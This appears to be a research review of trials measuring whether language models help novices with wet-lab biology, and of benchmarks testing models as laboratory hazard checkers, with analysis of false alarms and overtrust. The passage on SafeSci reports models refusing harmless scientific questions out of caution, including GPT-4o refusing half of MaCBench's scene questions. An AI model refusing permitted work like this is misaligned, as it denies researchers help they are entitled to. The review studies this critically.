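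The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They all completed safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use models and the internet, and the other 76 to a group that could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

The model group had access to all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the trial. These versions ran without the safety classifiers that usually block risky requests, so ordinary users might get less help with the same work.

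Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, so they had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. Staff mixed the two groups' samples before assessment, so the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

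There were five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, cell culture, cloning, virus production and measuring RNA. Cell culture, cloning and virus production were the core tasks because together they model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants did them as separate exercises with low-risk materials, so completing all three didn't amount to carrying out the whole process.

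#### Results by task

The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group. The table gives success rates in percent. A ratio above 1 favours the model group.

| Task | Models and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
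| All three core tasks | 5 | 7 | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82 | 78 | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69 | 55 | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Cloning | 16 | 18 | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18 | 12 | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The groups differed by only one person on the main outcome, and the confidence interval includes both a large harm and a large benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore weak evidence that models made no difference.

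The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture. If models had no effect, a gap in their favour at least as large as the one observed would arise about 6% of the time. The model group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the model group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that at least one result would be significant even if models had no effect.

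The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people reached the step in the model group than in the comparison group. The exception was the last step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, it suggests that models helped people start and make progress, even if few finished.

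#### The pooled estimate

Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that access to AI models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value) of 0.74 to 2.62.

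If 20% of beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the central estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with a model, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. Hong and colleagues call the benefit modest, which fairly describes the central estimate, but a laboratory would consider a rise from 20% to 50% very large. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

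### What experts had forecast

In a companion study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report a forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks.

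Both forecasts were too high, and the one for the model group was about five times the actual result. The predicted gain of 15 percentage points also looks too high, since the confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends only to about 7 points in the models' favour. But the trial doesn't rule out the forecasters' prediction that models would multiply success by 2.25. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for beginners, but it is less certain that they overestimated the relative benefit of models.

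Models have helped beginners much more on written work than in the laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't measure exactly how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory. But it is a good reason not to assume that a gain on written tasks predicts a gain in the laboratory.

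The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 is more optimistic. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times more likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. That result concerns planning, so it is compatible with Active Site's. The institute also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but that alone doesn't show that they succeeded because of AI, since a few people in Active Site's internet group completed the core tasks without it.

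Active Site chose its models partly because they had done well on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find faults in protocols. In the trial, high scores did not guarantee a large benefit to beginners. Participants switched freely between models, so the trial can't show whether the highest-scoring model would have helped most.

### Planning errors behind apparent bench failures

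One reading of the trial was that models had given people the knowledge they needed, but not the practical skill. In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organisation RAND tested this by going back to the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*

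The cloning task began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. They had to select materials from a list and choose a way to combine them before they needed any practical skill.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but many people had also requested wrong ones. Only 12 completed the task. The other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench, though some may have used the wrong materials. The notebooks recorded which materials people used in their last attempt.

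| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so 27 of the 44 apparent bench failures began with a planning error.

#### Why 12 out of 29 is not a causal estimate

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. This does not necessarily mean that better advice would have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. If it had, about 25 of the 60 people who requested materials would have succeeded, twice the actual number.

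That calculation holds only if people with bad plans would have done as well at the bench as those with workable ones. The researchers did not assign workable plans at random. Participants who checked their materials carefully may also have handled them more carefully, in which case 41% is too high for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed at the bench anyway, and describe 41% as how high the success rate could be.

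Using the last attempt may also inflate the 41% success rate. Someone who started with a workable plan, failed in the laboratory, wrongly blamed the plan and switched to a worse one would count as a planning failure and drop out of the 29, while someone who succeeded would have no reason to switch and would stay in. But people who had a good plan from the first day would have had more time to practise, which could raise their success rate above 41%.

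A trial could settle the question by giving a correct plan to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The counts also cover only the model group, so they don't show that using models caused more planning errors than searching the internet. The internet group faced the same choices, and 14 of its 76 members completed the task.

#### What newer models get right

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made, and that they handle badly written questions better. Since so many attempts failed in planning, better advice could plausibly make a large difference, and the researchers expect that future trials may find a greater benefit. They compared only the models' advice, so their results don't show how many beginners would follow it successfully.

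### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller study at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory gave a more favourable but much less certain result. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. Everyone attempted a three-day task, getting cells to produce a protein, and those who failed could try once more.

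| Outcome | With o1 (of 5) | Internet only (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 | 2 |

With five people in each group, a lead of three to one on the first attempt could easily be due to chance. If the model had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish regardless, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the model group about 26% of the time. By the end, the groups' totals differed by one person.

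The study's result is also hard to apply to someone working alone, because an expert offered help when participants got stuck, which could include help with writing a question for the model. Some of the successes in both groups may be partly due to the expert. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the task too easy for a good comparison, since most people without the model eventually finished it. But the expert's help may have made the task look easier than it was.

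The researchers acknowledge these limits and argue that watching how people use a model is at least as valuable as counting successes. In early sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice features, which participants found distracting. It repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The text-based o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down.

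### Wrong advice, poor questions and hands-on skill

The models helped less than expected at Active Site, possibly because they gave wrong advice, because beginners asked poor questions, or because beginners lacked the hands-on skill to use good advice.

The evidence that models gave wrong advice is strongest for cloning. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect answers about which materials to use. People in the model group submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but did not submit correct ones any sooner. In the reanalysis, 31 people used a plan that could not have worked. A model did not necessarily cause every unworkable plan, because people could also have misread or ignored correct advice.

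Poor questions may have caused some of the wrong advice, since beginners may not know which details matter or when to ask a follow-up question. In the trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images. Scale AI reports that in the study of computer-based tasks, the best model working alone often did better than novices using models. Some novices must therefore have failed to get the right answer from the model or rejected it.

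However, people who used the models more at Active Site weren't significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, and neither were those who uploaded more pictures. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since people who were struggling may have asked the most questions. The amount of use is also a poor measure of the quality of the questions.

Poor questions and wrong advice are hard to separate as causes of failure, because a vague question may get a wrong answer from one model and a useful one from another. If newer models handle vague questions better, beginners will get better advice without learning to ask clearer questions. Either training users or improving models could therefore fix some of these failures.

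Hands-on skill matters too. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 people failed at cloning. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Systems such as LabOS, which monitors the work through smart glasses, are designed to provide this kind of help.

Lack of hands-on skill does not explain the pattern across tasks well. People normally learn cell culture by working beside someone experienced, so researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. Yet more than half of each group succeeded, and this task showed the clearest sign of a benefit from models. Cloning, where much of the difficulty was in planning on a computer, was the only task on which the model group did slightly worse.

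Of the 65 people in the model group who didn't succeed at cloning, 31 had an unworkable plan, 17 had a workable plan but failed to carry it out, and 17 never requested materials. Planning errors were therefore the largest known obstacle, though better plans alone would not have been enough for everyone to succeed. Nobody has published similar counts for virus production, so the proportions there are unknown.

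The trial is also relevant to the sceptics' concern about misplaced trust. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Fluent answers did not keep users confident in the models when their experiments kept failing. A researcher who uses a model to check for hazards may not get the same correction, because a missed hazard usually goes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

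### What the results mean for trained scientists

A trained scientist could benefit more or less from a model than a beginner does. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask more precise questions, judge the answers and recognise mistakes. They suggest this may explain why other projects have reported good results when trained researchers work with AI. Experts can also carry out a plan once they have it.

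Experts have less to learn from the model in their own field. If a scientist already succeeds at a procedure 90% of the time, even a perfect assistant can only raise that rate to 100%, a factor of 1.11. The useful measures for such a scientist are time saved, better results or fewer wasted samples. Active Site's main outcome, whether someone could complete the tasks at all, would miss most of these benefits.

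There seems to be no published bench trial of trained scientists on a similar scale. Such a trial would be harder to run because a researcher with three years of experience and one with twenty may differ far more than two beginners do. Surveys and usage data can show what scientists do with AI, but they don't isolate its effect. For example, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a 2026 report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. Beginners show a similar gap between written and physical tasks, though the causes may differ.

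The trial is more informative about a new student, or a scientist who has to use an unfamiliar technique, but its conditions were artificial even for them. Active Site blocked email and messaging and gave no technical help, whereas a student can normally ask a supervisor or watch a colleague. The trial therefore measured how much a model helps someone who works alone and already has the internet, but it didn't test how much a model adds to ordinary supervision or whether it could replace any of it.

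### Whether anyone measured safety

Neither trial reports how many accidents or near misses each group had, so they can't show whether using a model makes laboratory work safer or more dangerous.

Both research teams also took care to prevent harm. At Active Site, trained safety officers watched the participants throughout. Romero-Severson and colleagues also had observers, and they argue that such studies should use only protocols in which no likely mistake could create a hazard. These precautions are right for inexperienced volunteers, but a good safety record under them would be little evidence about dangerous work, as with GPT-5's low-risk experiments at Ginkgo.

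*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos study, argues that confident but wrong instructions about equipment can waste hours and make people more likely to improvise unsafely. Neither trial measured how often this happened.

Future trials could collect some of the missing evidence without exposing anyone to extra danger. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 5,700 in total, with safety officers already present. If the officers recorded each time they had to step in, and why, researchers could compare the two groups directly. The officers would need to apply the same standard to both groups, preferably without knowing who was using a model.

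## Whether newer models, retrieval and training improve hazard checking

Many of the published failures in hazard checking come from models that their developers have since replaced. LabSafety Bench appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but it tested models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Optimists can therefore argue that the failures are limited to older models. Sceptics reply that general progress doesn't reliably improve safety judgement, and Zhou and colleagues support this with cases in which a newer or larger model did worse.

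The best way to settle the dispute would be to give later models the same questions and mark their answers in the same way, but few people have done this.

### The same tests on later models

LabSafety Bench has 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 free-text tasks drawn from 404 written scenarios. No one seems to have published a rerun of it on the leading models of late 2025 or 2026.

The nearest substitute is a study by Chakraborty and colleagues, who based their computer-generated images on LabSafety Bench's scenarios. Newer models that read a short description of the objects in each scene were very good at deciding whether it was dangerous, with F1 scores of 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro. However, these scores measure only yes-or-no verdicts, which are easier than listing every hazard. The original scenarios were also online by June 2025, so some newer models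 may have seen them in training.

Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests from the UK AI Security Institute, has spring 2026 results for two later models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2, on all 1,153 *MaCBench* questions. The benchmark's team posted scores for the four models from 2024 in *MaCBench Results*. The table gives percentages, and the 2026 results include only an overall score.

| Model | Whole benchmark | Compare the safety of two setups | Judge the safety of one scene |
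|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 39.7 | 47 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 57.1 | 53 | 34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3 | 41 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.0 | 47 | 29 |
| GPT-5 nano (4 March 2026) | 68.8 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 (23 April 2026) | 72.6 | – | – |

(Some of the posted task scores differ from the preprint's, by up to nine points in GPT-4o's case, probably because they come from a separate run.)

OpenAI's models clearly improved. GPT-5.2 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and even the small GPT-5 nano nearly matched the best model of 2024. But GPT-5.2 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 3.6 points, a small gain for about a year and a half. The 2026 runs used default settings, which don't prompt a model to reason step by step, so GPT-5.2 may score higher when it does.

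The overall score is a poor measure of safety knowledge, because only 55 of the 1,153 questions are about safety. GPT-4o answered about 22 of those 55 correctly. If GPT-5.2 had answered all 55 correctly, the 33 extra correct answers would account for only 2.9 points of its 15.5-point lead over GPT-4o. At least 12 points of that lead must come from other subjects, and possibly all of it does. The overall score was also a poor guide in the 2024 results, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the benchmark as a whole but scored half as much as Gemini 1.5 Pro on judging a single scene.

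The *MaCBench* leaderboard plots scores on each task separately by model release date and flags any model that scores below its predecessor. A laboratory choosing a model should use the safety-task scores and ignore the overall ranking.

Tests designed in 2026 also provide little evidence about how well newer models handle experimental safety. Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on LabOPBench, but only 21 of its 756 questions concern safety. A model that scored 50% on so few questions could plausibly have a true score between about 30% and 70%.

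There seems to be no published laboratory-safety score for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. Their achievements in mathematics and programming can't replace one, because it is disputed whether that kind of progress carries over to safety.

Evidence from slightly older models suggests that hazard checking is improving. On LABSHIELD, GPT-5.2 found more than twice as many of the unsafe factors as GPT-4o, and Sun and colleagues report that models with explicit reasoning assessed risks more accurately and consistently. Models from 2026 also avoid several of the planning mistakes that misled beginners in the Active Site trial. Models are probably improving, but nobody has shown that the newest ones are good enough to check a lab bench for hazards on their own.

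### Retrieval from safety manuals

Instead of waiting for a better model, a laboratory can give its current one more information through retrieval, which means looking up documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers. When Zhou and colleagues tried retrieval from safety manuals, it often lowered the models' scores, even though the method seems well suited to hazard checking because manuals already cover many of the dangers.

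Their system added the two best-matching passages to each question, each 500 tokens long, or roughly 750 words in total. The researchers suggest that the scores fell because of "contextual distraction", in which related but unhelpful text draws the model away from the details that matter.

One of the scenarios shows how retrieval could cause a model to miss a hazard. A technician mixes chemicals that release toxic gas in a fume hood. The hood's front panel, the sash, is at 18 inches, and cardboard boxes stacked nearby block the escape route. A good answer mentions both the gas and the boxes. Retrieval might return two passages about the correct sash height. A model that draws mainly on those passages could write a careful answer about ventilation but leave out the boxes, which it would have mentioned without retrieval.

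Limiting retrieval to two passages probably made it look less useful than it could be. If a scene has four hazards and the manual discusses each on a different page, two passages can cover at most half of them. That explains why retrieval might help very little, but not why scores fell, because the model could still use everything it had learned in training. The added text must have done harm, either because the search chose poor passages or because even good ones were distracting.

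More passages could make this better or worse, since they would bring in more of the relevant pages but also more irrelevant ones. A useful experiment would compare three versions of each question: one with no added text, one with an expert-chosen passage, and one with an unrelated passage of the same length. If the expert's passage raised scores, the search would need improving, whereas if it lowered them, the problem would be the model itself.

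An experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues bears on the distraction hypothesis, although it didn't test retrieval. They compared models' verdicts on the written scenes with and without hazard labels. The labels were accurate, but a beaker labelled "breakable" isn't necessarily broken. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.54 | 0.72 |
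| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The labels helped the weakest model, which seems to have lacked the knowledge. They hurt the three mid-ranked models, mainly by causing false alarms. The share of Mistral Medium 3's warnings that were false rose from 12% to 32%. The three strongest models hardly changed. True but unnecessary facts can distract a model, and the problem may fade as models improve. If so, the retrieval result from LabSafety Bench could already be out of date. But a few labels are much easier to ignore than 750 words from a manual, so checking this would require repeating the retrieval test on current models.

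### Chemistry tools

Zhou and colleagues also tested ChemCrow, which gives a language model access to chemistry software, and got mixed results. One plausible reason is that such tools mostly provide information about substances. They can supply missing facts about a compound's toxicity, but they can't help a model detect that a box is blocking the door, because no database contains that fact.

Retrieval and ChemCrow require no training on LabSafety Bench, so neither could have gained an advantage by learning its style of question. They showed no consistent benefit even on the benchmark's own scenarios, so the results give no reason to expect one on new kinds of scenario.

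### Training on safety questions

Training had a more consistent effect. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, continuing its training on a specialised set of examples, and its scores rose by 5 to 10 points. The gain is useful but modest: in a scene with four equally weighted hazards, 10 points is less than half the credit for one hazard.

The researchers trained the model on half of the benchmark's items and tested it on the rest. Each scenario in LabSafety Bench has several free-text tasks, so unless the researchers kept each scenario's tasks together, the model could have been trained on one question about a scenario and tested on another about the same scenario. The gain therefore shows that training helps with similar questions, but not that the model would recognise a danger in a kind of laboratory the benchmark doesn't cover. A large model might also gain less, because it starts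 with more of the knowledge that the training provides.

*SafeSci*, presented at ICML in 2026, takes the same approach on a far larger scale. It provides 1.5 million training examples and a separate test of about 250,000 questions across seven scientific fields. A program can check the answers, so no model judge is needed. The paper evaluated 24 models and found them careful in some areas and lax in others.

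The paper reports that fine-tuning on the data significantly improves "safety alignment", but its summary gives no figure for the gain and mentions no test on scenarios from outside the collection. The result is therefore evidence that training can help, but not that it helps with new kinds of scenarios.

SafeSci also uses "safety" to cover both knowledge that a model should share, such as first aid for a chemical spill, and the ability to recognise harmful requests that it should refuse, such as instructions for making a toxin. Getting better at refusing wouldn't necessarily help a researcher who wants a bench checked for hazards, and it could get in the way. GPT-4o refused half of MaCBench's questions about single scenes, and SafeSci also found models refusing harmless requests out of caution. SafeSci argues that whether a scientific question is safe should depend on its context, which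 is sensible for a laboratory, where a question about a toxic gas usually comes from someone trying to avoid exposure.

### Describing the scene before judging it

Models reason much better about a written scene than a pictured one, so another remedy is to first turn the picture into a structured description, which Chakraborty and colleagues call a scene graph. A scene graph might record that a bottle is open and near a burner. This is more precise than a caption, which may include both objects but not how close they are.

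The test started from written scenarios, which GPT-5 turned into scene graphs. An image generator produced five pictures from each graph, and Gemini 3 Pro rejected pictures that didn't match, leaving 1,207 of the original 1,970. The models being tested had to decide whether each scene contained a definite safety failure, such as a spill or missing eye protection.

The table gives F1 scores for four ways of presenting the scene, all without hazard labels. It leaves out the two models that often failed to give a readable answer when they had to write a graph.

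| Model | Image only | Image, with the model writing its own graph | Image and correct graph | Correct graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Every model did best when given the correct graph, but a laboratory won't normally have one unless a person has already inspected the bench. Realistically, the model would have to write its own graph from the image, which brought much smaller gains, and none for the two Gemini models.

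When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a graph first, the share of dangerous scenes it caught rose from 47% to 68%, but the share of its warnings that were correct fell from 94% to 73%. Across the whole collection, that means about 95 more dangerous images caught and about 100 more false alarms. Most laboratories would accept the extra false alarms for a serious hazard, but staff might start to ignore a camera system that interrupted them this often.

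The Gemini scores are probably too high. Gemini 3 Pro filtered the test's pictures, and it wrongly rejected many in which it failed to detect the hazard. People had checked a sample of 394 pictures, and Gemini 3 Pro rejected 125 that they considered correct. The test therefore lost many of the pictures that this model would have found hardest.

A yes-or-no verdict is also a lenient test. When models had to count the hazards they could see, Gemini 3 Pro's count from the image alone was off by 0.33 on average. That error is larger than it looks, because most scenes had no hazards. LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which missed every dangerous scene, was off by only 0.55.

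#### Training models to write the description

Very small models can't follow the instruction to write a graph. Two small versions of Qwen3.5 failed every time to produce a usable answer. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore developed a training method called SAGA (Scene-graph-Aware Guided Attention). SAGA trains the model on pictures and rewards it for writing a graph before its verdict and for getting the verdict right. It also uses a mask to push the model's attention towards the relevant part of the picture.

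The team trained three small models on 841 pictures and tested them on 256 others. It put all the pictures from each scenario in either the training set or the test set, so the models couldn't score well by memorizing scenes. The F1 score of the best model, Qwen3.5-2B, rose from 0.35 to 0.81, while its accuracy on general questions about images stayed about the same.

These test pictures still came from the same process as the training pictures. But unlike the fine-tuning experiment in LabSafety Bench, this study also tested its method on other kinds of material. The fullest results are for Gemma 4 2B, a small open model from Google.

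| Test pictures | Dangerous scenes caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New scenarios from the same collection | 27% | 51% |
| Pictures that Gemini 3 Pro had wrongly rejected | 12 of 63 | 22 of 63 |
| Household fire hazards adapted to a laboratory | 2 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Real photographs | 1 of 13 | 4 of 13 |

The training helped on every set, so SAGA is the only one of these remedies with direct evidence of a benefit on new kinds of scene. It raised very few false alarms, and none on the eight photographs of safe laboratories. But the sets are tiny, and the trained model still missed most of the dangers outside its own collection. Qwen3.5-2B did better on the photographs, catching 7 of the 13, up from one.

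The photographs came from the web and mostly show a single obvious violation, such as a blocked eyewash station. A laboratory ceiling camera would capture more crowded scenes and have to track events over time. SAGA analyses one picture at a time, so it can't detect a danger that is only apparent from the order of someone's actions.

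## How reliable a safety checker must be and what human review adds

None of these remedies lets a model find every hazard, so a laboratory that wants to use a model must decide how many missed hazards it can accept. It could require the model to miss none, to perform as well as a trained scientist, or just to improve on what its staff do now.

### Perfection, a trained scientist or present practice

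No human supervisor catches everything, so a laboratory that required perfection would rule out human checkers as well as AI models. British law doesn't require perfection. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, expects employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", whatever technology they use.

The best-known comparison with people comes from LabSafety Bench, in which Zhou and colleagues gave multiple-choice safety questions to 50 people, mostly students, who answered from memory. The participants averaged 65.52%, and the best scored 83%, close to GPT-4o's score. A model from 2024 could therefore answer this kind of question better than a typical student.

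The researchers reply that people in a laboratory can consult references and would then score almost perfectly. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. When they gave models extracts from safety manuals, the models' scores often fell. People may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page, but they also have to realise that they need to look something up, which is hard when they have never heard of the hazard.

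The benchmark has no human scores for its free-text scenarios, where no model scored above 70% at identifying hazards. The case for using a model would be much stronger if trained chemists scored 65% on that task than if they scored 95%. The fifty people who were tested were also mostly students, so they are a poor stand-in for trained scientists. On LABSHIELD's robot scenes, people with relevant training beat every model by more than 30 points.

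Current laboratory practice is a lower standard, because people already make serious mistakes without AI. Texas Tech University's *Oversight In Transcription Of Written Procedures Causes Explosion* (2016) describes an explosion that caused a student superficial injuries. The probable cause was a copying error that dropped a step from a published procedure. The University of Delaware's *Laboratory Incident* describes another explosion, which happened after a student loosely followed a published paper and skipped a recommended preparation step.

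Comparing a plan with the paper it came from is a well-defined task that even sceptics would give to a model. Neither report shows that a model would have caught the omission, but the comparison would have taken a few minutes and put nobody at risk.

How reliable a model must be depends mostly on whether it adds to an existing check or replaces it. If a supervisor reviews a plan as carefully as before and the model then finds one more hazard, the model has helped, even if it missed five others. A model that replaces the supervisor has to be at least as good as the supervisor.

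### How missed hazards add up

A score that seems good for a single hazard can be poor for a whole plan. If a plan has *n* hazards and the checker catches each one independently with probability *p*, the chance of catching them all is *pⁿ*. The table uses invented rates for a plan with ten hazards, two of which could seriously injure someone.

| Chance of catching each hazard | Chance of catching all ten | Chance of catching both serious ones |
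|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 49% |
| 95% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 98% |

A checker that catches 70% of hazards would almost never produce a complete list. One that catches 95%, which would be an excellent score on most tests, would still miss at least one hazard in two plans out of five. The last column, which covers only serious hazards, is less alarming and probably more relevant, since a laboratory can tolerate a list that omits a minor trip hazard. Even so, the 70% checker would miss at least one serious hazard in about half of all plans.

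A model's chances of catching each hazard are unlikely to be independent. It may find everything in a familiar kind of experiment and very little in an unusual one. At the extreme, it would catch all ten hazards in 70% of plans and none in the rest, so 70% of its lists would be complete. A model that missed exactly three hazards in every plan would also score 70% on average, but none of its lists would be complete. A laboratory would therefore learn more from a benchmark that reported how often a model's list was complete, or how often it included every serious hazard, than from one that reported an average.

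### What a second check adds

Most laboratories would have a person check the plan as well. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the person misses 20% of hazards and the model misses 30%. If their errors are independent, together they will miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of hazards. If the model misses everything the person misses, together they will still miss 20%, the same as the person alone.

The true figure is probably between these. People and models learn from many of the same safety texts, so both may overlook a hazard that the texts rarely mention. But a person in the room can see boxes blocking the exit, and a model may know about a rare reaction that the person never studied. A second model trained on similar data would probably share more of the first model's blind spots than a person would.

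These figures assume that the person searches as carefully as before. Someone who reads the model's list first may search less carefully for hazards that aren't on it. The next table uses the same invented rates to compare several ways of working. The last column assumes that a plan has ten hazards and that catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another.

| How the plan is checked | Hazards missed | Chance of catching all ten |
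|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20% | 11% |
| Person and model search separately, with independent errors | 6% | 54% |
| Person and model search separately, with fully overlapping errors | 20% | 11% |
| Person reads the model's list and finds half of what it missed | 15% | 20% |
| Person accepts the model's list without searching | 30% | 3% |

Someone who simply accepts the list does worse than someone working alone. At these rates, the combination beats the person alone only if the person finds more than a third of the hazards the model missed. Even the best arrangement in the table misses at least one hazard in almost half of all plans.

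The order of work therefore matters. If the researcher lists the hazards before seeing the model's list, the model can't influence that first search, and the researcher can then investigate any differences between the two lists. This takes longer than editing the model's draft, so using the model saves less time.

### Overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies. In a 2023 message to a chemical safety mailing list, *What we know − and don't know − about what caused UD's lab evacuation*, Jack Reidy of Stanford University gave one reason people may overtrust chatbots, writing that ChatGPT "gives correct and incorrect answers with equal confidence." Reidy called the evidence anecdotal, and models have improved greatly since then. But if a model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong, a reviewer can't use its tone to decide which statements to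 check.

In the Notre Dame survey, more than 30% of respondents rated their trust in models at 3 or higher out of 5, but the survey doesn't measure overtrust. Zhou and colleagues don't say how many people answered. If the share was only a little above 30%, most respondents had low trust. The survey also had no question about whether people checked the models' suggestions. A researcher who rates a model 4 and verifies every step is safer than one who rates it 2 but follows it without checking to meet a deadline.

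HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* describes an HSE report that lists overreliance among the risks of AI, because it could reduce employees' attention and undermine safety culture. The report also warns that staff may lose skills as AI takes over their tasks. That would gradually make human review less reliable. For example, a person who misses 20% of hazards this year might miss 30% after several years of editing a model's lists.

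HSE's ThinkSHARP project, planned for 2026/27, will study "cognitive offloading" (letting a tool do some of one's thinking) among people in major-hazard industries and critical infrastructure. Its results may not transfer directly to a university laboratory, where staff turnover is high and many of those doing the work are still learning.

A laboratory could test whether a model's hazard list makes its own staff less careful. It could take plans with known hazards, remove one serious hazard from each model-written list, and ask some people to review the list while others searched the plan without one. If the people with the list found the missing hazard less often, the list had made them less careful. No one should carry out the plans, and the reviewers shouldn't know that every list omits a hazard, because they would then search harder than usual.

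### The cost of false alarms

A model can avoid missing hazards by warning about nearly everything, but then somebody has to deal with the warnings. The problem is worst when real dangers are rare. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to screen 1,000 protocol steps, of which 20 are dangerous. The rates in this example are also invented.

If 20 of 1,000 steps are dangerous, a sensitive model that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe steps gives 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones. Only 28% of its warnings are correct. A more selective model that catches 80% of the dangerous steps and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones gives 16 correct warnings and about 10 false ones.

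On a test that counted only the hazards found, the sensitive model would score 95% and the selective model 80%. Zhou and colleagues scored free-text hazard lists this way, giving credit for each hazard covered and no penalty for false alarms. In the laboratory, the result depends on what staff do with the warnings. If they tire of the sensitive model and skip a third of its warnings at random, they will act on about 13 of the 20 dangers, compared with 16 for staff who read every warning from the selective model.

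False alarms also take time to dismiss. At five minutes each, the sensitive model's 49 false alarms would take about four hours, compared with under an hour for the selective model's 10. Catching three additional serious hazards may justify spending four hours, provided someone reads all the warnings.

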